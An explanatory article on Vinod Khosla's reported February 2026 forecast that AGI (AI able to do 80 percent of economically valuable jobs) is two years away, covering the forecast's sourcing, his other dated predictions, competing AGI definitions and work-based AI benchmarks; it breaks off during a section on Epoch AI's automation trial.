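# Vinod Khosla's February 2026 forecast that AGI is two years away

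## What Khosla said in February 2026

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-American venture capitalist and one of the best-known investors in Silicon Valley. He studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon, and business at Stanford. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Vinod Khosla*, he co-founded Daisy Systems, which made engineering design tools, and was the founding chief executive of the computer company Sun Microsystems. At 71, he leads Khosla Ventures, which manages more than $15 billion, according to Shibu's *This Billionaire Investor in OpenAI and Instacart* (2026). The firm was an early investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

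The forecast attributed to Khosla dates from February 2026, the month he spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It is usually stated as a prediction that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do 80 percent of economically valuable jobs, is about two years away, which would be around February 2028.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read X-rays. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it. Khosla's test is economic and depends on the difference between tasks and jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a contract or reading a scan. A job is all the tasks and responsibilities that an employer pays one worker for. A radiologist reads scans but also confers with surgeons, trains juniors and is accountable for mistakes, so a program that reads scans well has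 taken over one of the radiologist's tasks but not yet the job.

Capability and deployment are also distinct. Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody tries it. Deployment is the use of AI by employers and customers in ordinary work, and it can trail capability by years. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026), a Princeton computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI systems, argued that no milestone in a company's lab "will suddenly put us all out of work", even if one takes seriously the idea of AI that improves itself. Khosla expects far more upheaval than Narayanan does, but he also distinguishes what AI can do from what people let it do, at least when he speaks more carefully.

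### Where the two-year figure comes from

The "about two years" wording has no known first-hand source. It may have come from the session Khosla held with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at IIT Delhi on the morning of 20 February. Khosla mentioned that session in the afternoon, in a public conversation hosted by India's investment agency, but what he repeated from it was Altman telling the students that the cost of using AI had fallen a thousandfold in 18 months. Digital Watch's *Invest India Fireside Chat* (2026) is a machine-made transcript of the afternoon conversation.

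Two other remarks from the same week are similar to the missing one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Altman told the summit the world might be "only a couple of years away" from early versions of true superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Khosla himself spoke of "the next year or two" in his keynote on 19 February, but he was talking about free AI tutors, doctors and farm advisers for Indians, and he had opened by saying he would not discuss where the technology was going. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Vinod Khosla* (2026) has the full text. Either remark could have turned into "Khosla expects AGI in two years" after a few retellings. There is no evidence that this happened, and Khosla may well have given Altman or a reporter exactly that date.

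The 80 percent figure is better documented, because Khosla had been using it for months. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered in July 2025, he said that within five years AI would be able to do 80 percent of "any economically valuable job humans can do". He added that "80% of all jobs can be done by an AI", which is a different claim, and he often switches between the two.

Khosla does not always define AGI as the ability to do 80 percent of the world's jobs. On the afternoon of 20 February he told his interviewer, the former Intel executive Nivruthi Rai, that AGI was the old name and that people now speak of artificial superintelligence, which would have to "far exceed the capacity of the human brain" in creativity and in linking ideas. Rai had suggested that a country with limited money should pick 20 to 50 precise uses for AI, but Khosla called specialised intelligence a short-term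 mistake. He said the right course was to build one general intelligence and then train it for particular work, much as IIT Delhi takes in a bright first-year student and turns out an electrical engineer. A system could pass the 80 percent test and still fall well short of superintelligence. Forecasting superintelligence within two years would be much bolder than his already bold forecast for the 80 percent test, and nothing on record from that week shows him doing so.

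### The week of the summit

Khosla's statement that drew the most attention was published on 16 February, before the summit sessions had properly begun. In *AI Summit 2026*, an interview by Mattoo (2026) in the *Hindustan Times*, he said that two of India's largest service industries would "almost completely disappear" within five years. These were IT services, which builds and runs other companies' software under contract, and business process outsourcing (BPO), which covers routine work such as customer support and payroll. He said most professions that rely on expertise would disappear within 15 years. Business Today (2026) quoted more of the interview, including his prediction that both industries would disappear "almost certainly within the next five years". He also said that politics would determine much of how AI spreads, and that some countries would probably slow it down.

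At the summit the next day, Khosla said that by 2050 people might not need jobs at all. New India Abroad (2026) reported this alongside the five-year warning about outsourcing.

In his keynote on 19 February, Khosla talked about services for the poorer half of India. The host introduced him as the man who has argued that AI will replace 80 percent of jobs, but Khosla did not discuss that figure. He said that an AI tutor from his wife's non-profit, CK-12, had already helped four million Indian students, and that an AI doctor could follow almost at once. Apart from physical examination, he said, there was "very little a human doctor can do" that the AI could not already do. He still wanted a human physician to approve the AI's conversations for the first couple of years, as if it were a new medical graduate, and he expected the need for supervision to fade within two or three years. So even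 where Khosla believes the capability already exists, he expects some years to pass before anyone relies on it unsupervised.

Khosla said the most about timing in the Invest India conversation on 20 February. The transcript is unreliable in places. It calls his firm "Coastal Ventures", names Tennessee as the state governed by an Indian chief minister, and repeats one sentence about computing efficiency many times. But the passages on timing are clear enough and consistent with each other.

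Rai asked whether the trillions going into AI data centres were a sound investment. Khosla said they were, provided that people could deploy the technology widely. He had no doubt about the technology itself. He said its capability in four or five years would be "far greater than almost anybody in the room expects", and that even the optimists present were underrating it. The risk he saw was political. "Till AI is beneficial and not scary, we won't get deployment", he said, citing German politicians who did not want robots working in shops on Sundays because people are not allowed to. This was the reason for the free doctors and tutors, since he expected voters who had already gained something from AI to put up with it when it reached their jobs.

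Then Rai brought up the outsourcing prediction. Khosla said every journalist he met had asked about it, but "the journalists never report their timeframes". He predicted that within five years an AI would be able to do almost everything the outsourcing firms do. On how long the change itself would take, he said, "Whether it takes till 2027 or 2035, hard to predict". It might be slow, he explained, because a company such as General Electric or Citibank will honor a five-year contract it has signed. But outsourced work is unusually easy to replace, since a chief executive who drops a contractor upsets nobody on the company's own payroll.

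In that answer, Khosla gave one date for capability and a wide range for replacement in a single industry. He gave no such range for jobs in general.

Khosla's complaint about journalists is only partly fair. Digital Watch did what he objected to in its summary above the transcript, which says he accepts that AI will replace the industry within five years and doesn't mention 2035. But four days earlier, in words Business Today printed as a direct quotation, Khosla himself had said the industry would disappear within five years, and he gave no separate date for the technology. The reporters who wrote that up did report his timeframe, and he loosened it afterwards.

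He also expected quick progress partly because AI was becoming cheaper to run. If the price had really dropped a thousandfold in 18 months, he thought a further hundredfold drop over the next two years was almost likely, and lower prices would make AI practical for more uses. He also expected AI to speed up research. A company with ten scientists would soon have a thousand, most of them software, and would make discoveries correspondingly faster. He expected AI to be doing almost all of the research he had in mind in "five years probably" and "definitely" within ten, which means between 2031 and 2036. That seems slightly inconsistent with general intelligence arriving in early 2028, though a system might pass the 80 percent test by doing accounts and customer support long before it could run a laboratory.

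### His dates from 2024 to 2026

Khosla has made many dated predictions about AI and work, and his February 2026 forecast makes more sense alongside the others. The record is uneven because it mixes direct quotation with reporters' paraphrase, and two of the most striking entries are publicity copy.

In an essay that Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024, Khosla suggested that a million two-legged robots might be doing drudge work in ten years. By the following summer, his dates were much closer. *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs*, published by New India Abroad, reports that he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast that AI would be able to do most of the work in 80 percent of all jobs "within the next three to five years". When Business Today (2025) reported his views on 4 August, its headline mentioned only five years. Later reporters have done much the same.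 Shibu's May 2026 article has a headline that gives five years, but it quotes him as saying "by 2030", which was then less than four years away.

Khosla told institutional investors at Stanford that the date was "well before 2030" (*Khosla warns of disrupted decade before AI boom brings abundance*, 2025). On a Fortune podcast in March 2026, he said "about 2030", which he described as four years away (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's write-up two days later listed physicians, accountants, chip designers and salespeople among the jobs he had in mind (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, at the Hill and Valley Forum, he called a free AI doctor for everyone on Earth a project for the next two or three years and, according to Fortune (2026), named politics as the biggest danger to adoption.

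In a June interview with Mukesh Bansal, Khosla gave most human doctors five years, except surgeons and others who work with their hands (*Vinod Khosla's Warning for India's IT Industry*, 2026). In July, he said Elon Musk's prediction that money would stop mattering could be true in 2036, but "only if the politics permits" (Lichtenberg, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, 2026).

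Khosla Ventures' publicity copy for an undated podcast episode mentions "his belief that AGI is already here". In a note on another event, the firm's *Thought Provoking* says Khosla declared that AI "already performs 80% of valuable jobs". If he believed that, he would have had no reason to keep telling interviewers that it would take until 2030. The copywriter may have changed "will be able to" to "already", or Khosla may think that AGI has arrived in some looser sense. Neither line is a direct quotation from him, so both deserve less weight than a dated statement in his own words.

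| When he spoke | What the date is for | His date | On the calendar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A million two-legged robots doing drudge work | Ten years | 2034 | Fortune |
| July 2025 | AI able to do 80% of any economically valuable job | Within five years | By mid-2030 | Fortune |
| July 2025 | No more need to work | By 2040 | 2040 | Fortune |
| About August 2025 | AI able to do most of 80% of all jobs | Three to five years | August 2028 to August 2030 | New India Abroad |
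| 2025 | AI able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | "Well before 2030" | Before 2030 | *Khosla warns of disrupted decade before AI boom brings abundance* |
| Undated | AGI | "Already here" (his firm's wording) | None | Khosla Ventures |
| 16 February 2026 | IT services and BPO gone | Within five years | Early 2031 | Business Today |
| 16 February 2026 | Most expertise-based professions gone | Within 15 years | Early 2041 | Mattoo |
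| 17 February 2026 | People may not need jobs | By 2050 | 2050 | New India Abroad |
| 19 February 2026 | AI tutors, doctors and farm advisers for all Indians | "The next year or two" | 2027 to early 2028 | Digital Watch |
| 20 February 2026 | AI able to do nearly all outsourced work | Within five years | Early 2031 | Digital Watch |
| 20 February 2026 | AI actually replacing that work | "2027 or 2035" | 2027 to 2035 | Digital Watch |
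| February 2026 | AGI, by the 80 percent test | About two years | Early 2028 | No first-hand source |
| March 2026 | AI able to do 80% of all jobs | "Starting in about 2030" | About 2030 | Fortune |
| March 2026 | A free AI doctor for everyone | Two or three years | 2028 to 2029 | Fortune |
| May 2026 | AI able to do 80% of jobs | By 2030 | 2030 | Shibu |
| June 2026 | Most human doctors no longer necessary | Five years | Mid-2031 | *Vinod Khosla's Warning for India's IT Industry* |
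| July 2026 | Money no longer matters, if politics permits | 2036 | 2036 | Lichtenberg |

Khosla's forecasts appear to zigzag mostly because the rows cover different things: AI tutors, the end of an export industry, and a world without wages, which is decades off. He can expect each on a different date without having changed his mind.

Some of the discrepancy remains, however. In the rows about AI being able to do 80 percent of jobs, the dates cluster around 2030 and hardly move from July 2025 to May 2026. The earliest date his quoted words allow is August 2028, the near end of "three to five years", unless "well before 2030" is stretched further than he may have meant. Early 2028 is earlier than all of these. The March podcast also came out less than two weeks after the Invest India conversation, yet it gives a date about two years later for the same thing, by the definition that comes with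 the forecast. He might have changed his mind in February and changed it back by March, but that is hard to believe. It seems more likely that he was speaking loosely, that he had a lower bar for AGI in mind that week, or that somebody else's two years were attributed to him. On any of these readings, "about 2030" is the better-attested date for the 80 percent test, and February 2028 is the stricter one to hold him to.

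Khosla's dates for the end of necessary work conflict. He said 2040 in July 2025 and 2050 in February 2026. The 2050 figure may be the outlier, since it comes from a newspaper's paraphrase and by June he was again talking about a world before 2040 in which 95 percent of people are better off. His forecasts also drift somewhat because he habitually says "five years", which meant 2030 in July 2025 but 2031 in June 2026. If he keeps saying that, his deadline will never arrive. But he also gave 2030 as a fixed year in March and again in May, which is evidence that his deadline for the 80 percent claim in particular isn't moving.

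Khosla may not care much about the exact year. Looking back on the OpenAI investment in the June interview, he said he cared about how consequential AI would be once it came, and that whether this took two years or ten "didn't matter". At Invest India he told a story about pitching Daisy Systems in 1980, when he offered to change the assumptions in his financial projections until they gave whatever answer the investor wanted. That attitude suits venture capital, where a fund can survive being a few years early if what it bet on turns out to be enormous. Whether the year is 2028 or 2035 matters much more to a worker choosing a degree or a government planning for lost payroll taxes.

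## What "80 percent of economically valuable jobs" means

Whether Khosla's forecast comes true depends on the test for AGI as well as the date, and he has worded that test in three ways with different meanings.

Khosla's simplest wording refers to whole jobs. In Semafor's *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*, an interview from when he still allowed 25 years for it, he said that "80% of all jobs will be capable of being done by an AI". Taken literally, this means AI could do everything that four in five workers do, while the fifth worker's job might not change.

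In July 2025, Khosla said AI can do 80 percent of the work within each job, as Lutz (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*. That claim applies to surgeons and plumbers as much as accountants, but it leaves a fifth of every job to a person.

The wording Khosla has explained most fully combines these two. His essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* shortens it to "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more", and includes psychiatrists, farm workers and chip designers among those jobs. His summary of the essay gives the fuller version, that AI can perform "80% of the work in 80% of all jobs". Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, understood him the same way.

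This "80 percent of 80 percent" explains Khosla's remark in March 2026 that "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" will be within AI's ability, which appears in the transcript accompanying Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). He seems to have left out a step that he had given at Stanford the year before. *Khosla warns of disrupted decade before AI boom brings abundance* reports him saying there that at least 80 percent of jobs "could be done 80 per cent by an AI", and so "roughly two-thirds". Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives 0.64, a little under two-thirds. *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the March remark in full under a headline that includes only the 80 percent.

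The 64 percent is a share of work, but Khosla calls it a share of jobs. Even if AI can do about two-thirds of what people are paid to do, it doesn't follow that AI can do two-thirds of their jobs, which is a bigger claim.

Sometimes a single sentence mixes the wordings. Khosla's remark on Nikhil Kamath's podcast begins "there isn't a job where AI won't be able to do 80 percent", which is a claim about every job. New India Abroad printed the remark twice, ending it once with "of 80 percent of all jobs" and once with "of all jobs", and neither version could be used to grade a forecast.

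The version Khosla has put in writing, with the arithmetic, is the easiest of the three to satisfy. It requires an AI to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs. An AI that could do 80 percent of jobs outright would pass that test, and so would one that could do 80 percent of the work in every job, but an AI could pass it without doing either. The February forecast is usually stated as "able to do 80 percent of economically valuable jobs", which sounds like the version about whole jobs. In February 2028, Khosla could point to a system that does most of the work in most jobs and say he was right, a critic could reply that the same system cannot do a single job from start to finish, and both could be describing it accurately.

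### A hundred workers

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours. AI can do four-fifths of the work in 80 of their jobs and none of the work in the other 20. It can then do 64 percent of all the hours worked (80 × 0.8), but it cannot do any job completely.

Now suppose each of the 20 earns twice as much as each of the 80. If each of the 80 earns one unit, total pay is 80 + 40 = 120 units. Assuming every hour within a job is worth the same, the work AI can do is still worth 64 units, or 53 percent of the total. If each of the 80 instead earned twice as much as each of the 20, the share would be 128 out of 180, or 71 percent.

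| Wording | Hours AI can do | Jobs AI can do completely | Share of pay, if the 20 earn double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of jobs, outright | 80% | 80 | 67% |
| 80 percent of the work in every job | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs | 64% | 0 | 53% |

(The 67 percent in the table is a coincidence and has nothing to do with Khosla's "two-thirds".)

The total of 64 percent of hours is based on the harsh assumption that AI could do none of the work in the other 20 jobs. If AI could do half of that work, the total would rise to 74 percent. Khosla says "at least" and "maybe more", so 64 percent is best taken as the minimum his wording requires.

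The column of complete jobs matters most to the workers. If AI can do 80 jobs outright, an employer can manage without those 80 people, and the remaining 20 carry on as before. If AI can do only four-fifths of each of the 80 jobs, the work left over adds up to 16 full jobs. An employer who can pool that work needs only 16 of the 80 people, provided customers don't ask for more. But if each leftover part has to stay with the person who knows the client or signs the form, the employer still needs all 80. At Stanford, Khosla gave an example of pooling, a company with $100 million in annual revenue that had replaced its entire accounting team with one person and an AI-based system. The example shows how an AI that can't do a whole job could still remove nearly all the jobs in a department, though Khosla didn't name the company and one accounting department is not much to generalize from.

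### What the definition leaves open

The example counts workers, then hours, then pay. Khosla has never settled on one of these measures. He could also be counting occupations, so that "accountant" is one job however many accountants there are, and this can change the answer completely. If the 80 workers were spread over five large occupations and the other 20 each had their own, AI could do most of the work in only five of 25 occupations, or 20 percent.

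The choice between hours and pay also matters on a national scale. In the March interview, Khosla put labor at $15 trillion of American GDP. Sixty-four percent of that is $9.6 trillion, and 53 percent is about $8 trillion. The value of the work the same system can do therefore differs by about $1.6 trillion a year, depending on whether well-paid people hold the jobs it can't do.

Khosla's May 2025 slides, also titled *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, contain his only visible attempt to say what he is counting. For manual jobs such as retail clerk and farm worker, one slide gives "80% of 80% (by volume)". He does not define volume, which could be the number of workers, their hours or their output of goods. Another slide applies the same 80 percent of 80 percent to jobs he calls "non-labor", such as doctor, engineer and accountant. Two separate tests are stricter than one for the whole economy, since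 good results in offices can't make up for bad ones on farms. In later interviews he went back to a single figure for all jobs.

"Economically valuable" is also vague. It most naturally means paid work, but when Khosla stressed at Stanford that he meant all jobs, he included "home chefs", most of whom are unpaid. In February, he told Mattoo of the *Hindustan Times* that AI would be better than most people at most things within five years, but he excluded art, literature and song, which people do pay for. A photo caption in Lutz's article changed the phrase to "high-value jobs", which suggests well-paid ones. Fortune used generative AI for the first draft of that article, but it is unclear whether the caption came from that draft.

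It is also unclear whether "can do" means as well as a beginner, an average worker or an expert. Khosla predicts in the essay that AI will mostly do the job better than people, but that prediction doesn't define how well a system must do it to count.

He also sets no limit on cost. He told Mattoo that robotic labor would cost two or three dollars an hour instead of 20, so perhaps he assumes AI will be cheap. But a system that needed $500 worth of computing to do an hour's bookkeeping would be able to do the work, and no employer would want it. Researchers who survey experts about AI use a more careful definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) summarizes their "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a far higher bar than Khosla's, but it covers quality, cost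 and supervision.

Supervision may be the largest gap, because Khosla expects so much of it at first. He describes AI "interns" working under a human accountant or physician, four to each professional. In the summary of his essay, he gives this stage five to ten years and expects it to double or triple productivity. If AI could do 80 percent of a job and nobody had to check its work, the job would take a person a fifth of the old time, and productivity would rise fivefold. Checking could explain the difference. If a person spent ten minutes checking each piece of AI work that would once have taken an hour, the whole job would take a third of the old time and productivity would triple. With about 22 minutes of checking, productivity would only double. Khosla gives no such figures, and he may expect the interns to do less than 80 percent. But if its work needs checking, a system could pass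 an 80 percent test and still leave people with a third or a half of the work.

His slides distinguish AI interns from the "AI workers" that come later. A judge who counts the interns as well could decide that AI has passed the test years before a stricter judge would, who counts only the workers.

Khosla has named no panel, dataset or procedure for judging the forecast, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a system is "able to do" a job if employers are not using it. Low adoption in 2028 would not by itself prove him wrong, since he separates what AI can do from what people let it do. People would then be left to argue over demonstrations, many of them staged by companies with products to sell.

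### Other definitions of AGI

Khosla's phrase resembles the description of AGI in OpenAI's charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Aguilera Briones groups the charter's definition with others based on labor markets and criticizes it for much the same gaps, because it sets no boundaries for occupations, quality, supervision, cost or time.

A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Khosla's, or the reverse. "Most" in OpenAI's definition presumably means more than half, so a system that worked on its own and outperformed people at 55 percent of the work, however one counted it, would meet that definition but fail every version of Khosla's. An adequate but mediocre system that did 80 percent of the work under supervision might meet Khosla's definition but not OpenAI's, because it would be neither autonomous nor better than people.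 The definitions can also give different results when work is counted by pay. If each of the 20 workers in the example earned three times as much as each of the 80, AI could do 64 units of work out of 140, or 46 percent. That system would pass Khosla's test of 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs but would not do "most" of the valuable work.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that they rate a system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, or how wide a range of tasks it does that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a "Competent" system as performing at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso"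 at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems from around 2024 were at "Emerging", the level below Competent. Aguilera Briones notes that Competent is the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

Khosla's 80 percent of 80 percent has a similar structure, with depth inside each job and breadth across jobs. But he multiplies them into one number, which loses information. An AI that could do 64 jobs out of 100 completely and nothing in the other 36 would also score 64 percent, but its consequences would be very different from those of the AI in the example. DeepMind's scheme keeps the two ratings separate, though not perfectly. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that it rates generality only as "narrow" or "general", and proposed five degrees of it.

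A system could reach DeepMind's Competent level without being able to do physical work, and so fail Khosla's test. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of Morris and colleagues' table, in which "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Khosla includes line cooks and farm workers when he speaks of all jobs, even though he told Mattoo that robots were about five years behind intellectual work. If more than 20 percent of jobs were mainly physical and robots could not do them, an AI could not reach 80 percent of jobs, however well it did non-physical work.

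*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by mental ability rather than by work, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which came out of a century of statistical work on which mental abilities tend to go together. The test covers ten broad abilities from the theory, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and each counts for 10 percent of the score. A system that scores 100 percent is AGI.

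They tested two OpenAI models, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Those scores are now out of date, but the pattern in them still helps show how the test works. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can therefore mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia and be much less useful than its score suggests.

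Khosla's 80 percent figure carries the same risk. The 20 percent of a job that AI can't do may be a minor chore, or it may be something the other tasks depend on, such as remembering what a client asked for last spring. An AI without that memory could do 80 percent of the tasks and still be no good as an employee.

A system could also score 100 percent on the Hendrycks test and fail Khosla's. The Hendrycks test leaves out physical skill and "specialized economically valuable know-how", and a well-educated adult can't treat cancer or design a chip without years of further training. But an AI with every ability on the list could presumably learn those jobs, perhaps quickly. Khosla recommended a similar approach in Delhi, with general intelligence first and job training afterwards. So a perfect score might come some time before an AI passed the 80 percent test, and be a good sign that one soon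 would.

Passing Khosla's test doesn't guarantee passing the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, either. A large collection of narrow programs, one for tax returns and another for X-rays, might do 80 percent of the work in most jobs even if none of them resembled an educated adult. Khosla says "an AI", in the singular, which may rule this out. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Khosla's test lies somewhere between their AGI and their Replacement AI.

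Because these definitions differ so much, people can look at the same systems and disagree by years about when AGI arrives. *2026: This is AGI*, from another venture capital firm, Sequoia Capital, declares that "AGI is here, now." Its first example is coding agents, AI systems that write and test software over many steps with little human direction. By Khosla's definition, they would be evidence about one group of occupations. Aguilera Briones tested a stronger version of the claim, that AI was already AGI because it beat educated adults at many mental tasks, against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family that counts performance on chosen tasks. The result was inconclusive under the economic definitions because nobody had shown that AI could take over enough labor. One person did all the scoring, so the details are open to argument,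 but it is hard to see how the economic result could have been different.

### Is work a good way to define AGI?

Khosla's approach is attractive because people can observe work. They can check whether an invoice is correct or a customer's problem has been solved. Psychological tests are harder to interpret, since a test that measures memory in a person may measure something else in a machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's levels, criticizes existing tests for missing part of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. For jobs, there are at least plenty of workers to compare a machine with.

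Work is also what most people outside the field want to know about. A finance ministry that relies on payroll taxes needs to know how much paid labor AI could take over, and when; it has little use for a mental rotation score. Aguilera Briones considers this the best defense of economic definitions, because they measure "the thing society actually cares about".

The main objection is that such definitions mix up intelligence with economics. An employer may replace a worker with a machine because it is cheap and can run day and night, which is little evidence of how well it thinks. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the iPhone, which has made billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They add that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered counting AI as AGI when it could generate $100 billion in profit, a test that a clever advertising program might pass. Farming is an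 older example. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, and machines without general intelligence now do most of that work.

The objection is good if the question is whether a machine thinks as broadly as a person. It is weaker against Khosla, who is mostly predicting what will happen to work. His forecast would change little if he dropped the term AGI and kept the 80 percent figure.

A more practical difficulty is that jobs change, partly because of AI. Suppose software can do four-fifths of an accountant's work. Firms may then rebuild the job around the other fifth, so that after a few years an accountant is someone who advises clients and deals with the tax office. AI could then do very little of an accountant's job. Khosla also expects new kinds of jobs, and notes in the essay that there were no film producers before the film camera. If people keep moving into work that AI can't yet do,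 AI could improve every year without ever being able to do 80 percent of the jobs that exist at the time.

Counting by pay makes this worse. Khosla expects expertise to become nearly free once AI can supply it. If that happens, the work AI does best will account for a shrinking share of all pay, so AI's success will make it seem to do a smaller part of the valuable work.

Fixing the list of jobs and the wages at a particular date would solve both problems. Some forecasters already do something like this. Aguilera Briones describes a threshold, common in research on AI risk, that is met when AI could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone has automated them. Khosla has never named a base year, but early 2026 is the obvious choice for a forecast made in February 2026. The list of jobs would not change much in two years, so the base year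 matters more for his predictions about 2040 and 2050, by which time the jobs of 2026 may be an odd benchmark.

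## How much professional and office work AI can do

No one has tested AI on a representative sample of all jobs, so there is no direct measure of how close it is to Khosla's 80 percent. The closest substitutes are benchmarks that researchers have built from work people are normally paid to do. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the autumn of 2026, AI easily beat the professionals on some of these benchmarks and failed every task on another. The results vary so much mainly because the benchmarks differ in how large each task is and in who decides whether the work is good enough.

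### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers in 23 fields of remote work. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, or at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with what the paid professional delivered. The agent gets credit for a project only if they judge its version at least as good.

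The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a client who wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colors of gold. The version by Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, was much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude. For another project, a bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block.

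The scores have risen quickly. The first five scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety, and the other four come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| AI system | Projects done at least as well as the professional | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
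| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of the early rise came from better working conditions for the AI. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. But better conditions can't explain why Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1, released only months earlier.

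This is probably the best evidence for Khosla's forecast, because the clients had really wanted the work and the AI had to finish it. But much of the sample is design and media work, which few people do for a living. The format also suits AI, because somebody has already found the client, worked out what the client wants and written it down before a project enters the test. Those tasks can be a large part of a freelancer's job.

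### Office tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary professions, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human expert's. In late 2025 the best models were already "approaching industry experts" in quality and improving steadily. Models have since improved so much on harder tests that the best of them very likely now match or beat the experts on most of these tasks.

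The tasks are fairly short, however. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours of expert time for the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, with one reference file to read. The paper adds 83 tasks from 36 other occupations, including purchasing managers and environmental scientists, with a median of four hours and six files, which seems closer to real assignments.

The newer GDPval scores mostly come from a variant, GDPval-AA, which rates models against each other in points, as in chess. In version 2, Fable 5.1 had 1,853 points and Claude Opus 5 had 1,824, according to Vellum, a software company. By the usual chess formula, that 29-point lead means Fable 5.1 would win about 54 percent of comparisons between the two. These ratings help in choosing between models, but they don't measure how either one compares with a human accountant.

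A model can also lead on general office tasks and still do badly in a particular profession. CodingFleet reproduces Anthropic's results from June 2026, in which Fable 5 came first on both GDPval-AA, the general test, and the Legal Agent Benchmark, but scored only 13.3 percent on the legal one. The runner-up on legal work scored 10.4 percent and one rival scored zero. Those figures are two versions old and probably too low now, since Fable 5.2 has pulled far ahead on freelance projects.

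In November, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, released GDPx, a test of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Chip design is also on Khosla's list of jobs that AI will be able to do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, even though they considered it bad at software engineering. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to follow the work where the most powerful models will matter most. "Many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2," they wrote. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but Khosla's 80 percent has to include council clerks and letting agents, so even a perfect score on GDPx would leave most office jobs untested.

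Of the tests in Anthropic's results, AutomationBench comes closest to measuring routine business processes. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent, up from 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent. Khosla expects the outsourcing industry to disappear, so he would presumably be more interested in this rise than in the one in chip design.

### One employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tried to automate some of its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and scored the results on what they would check in an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

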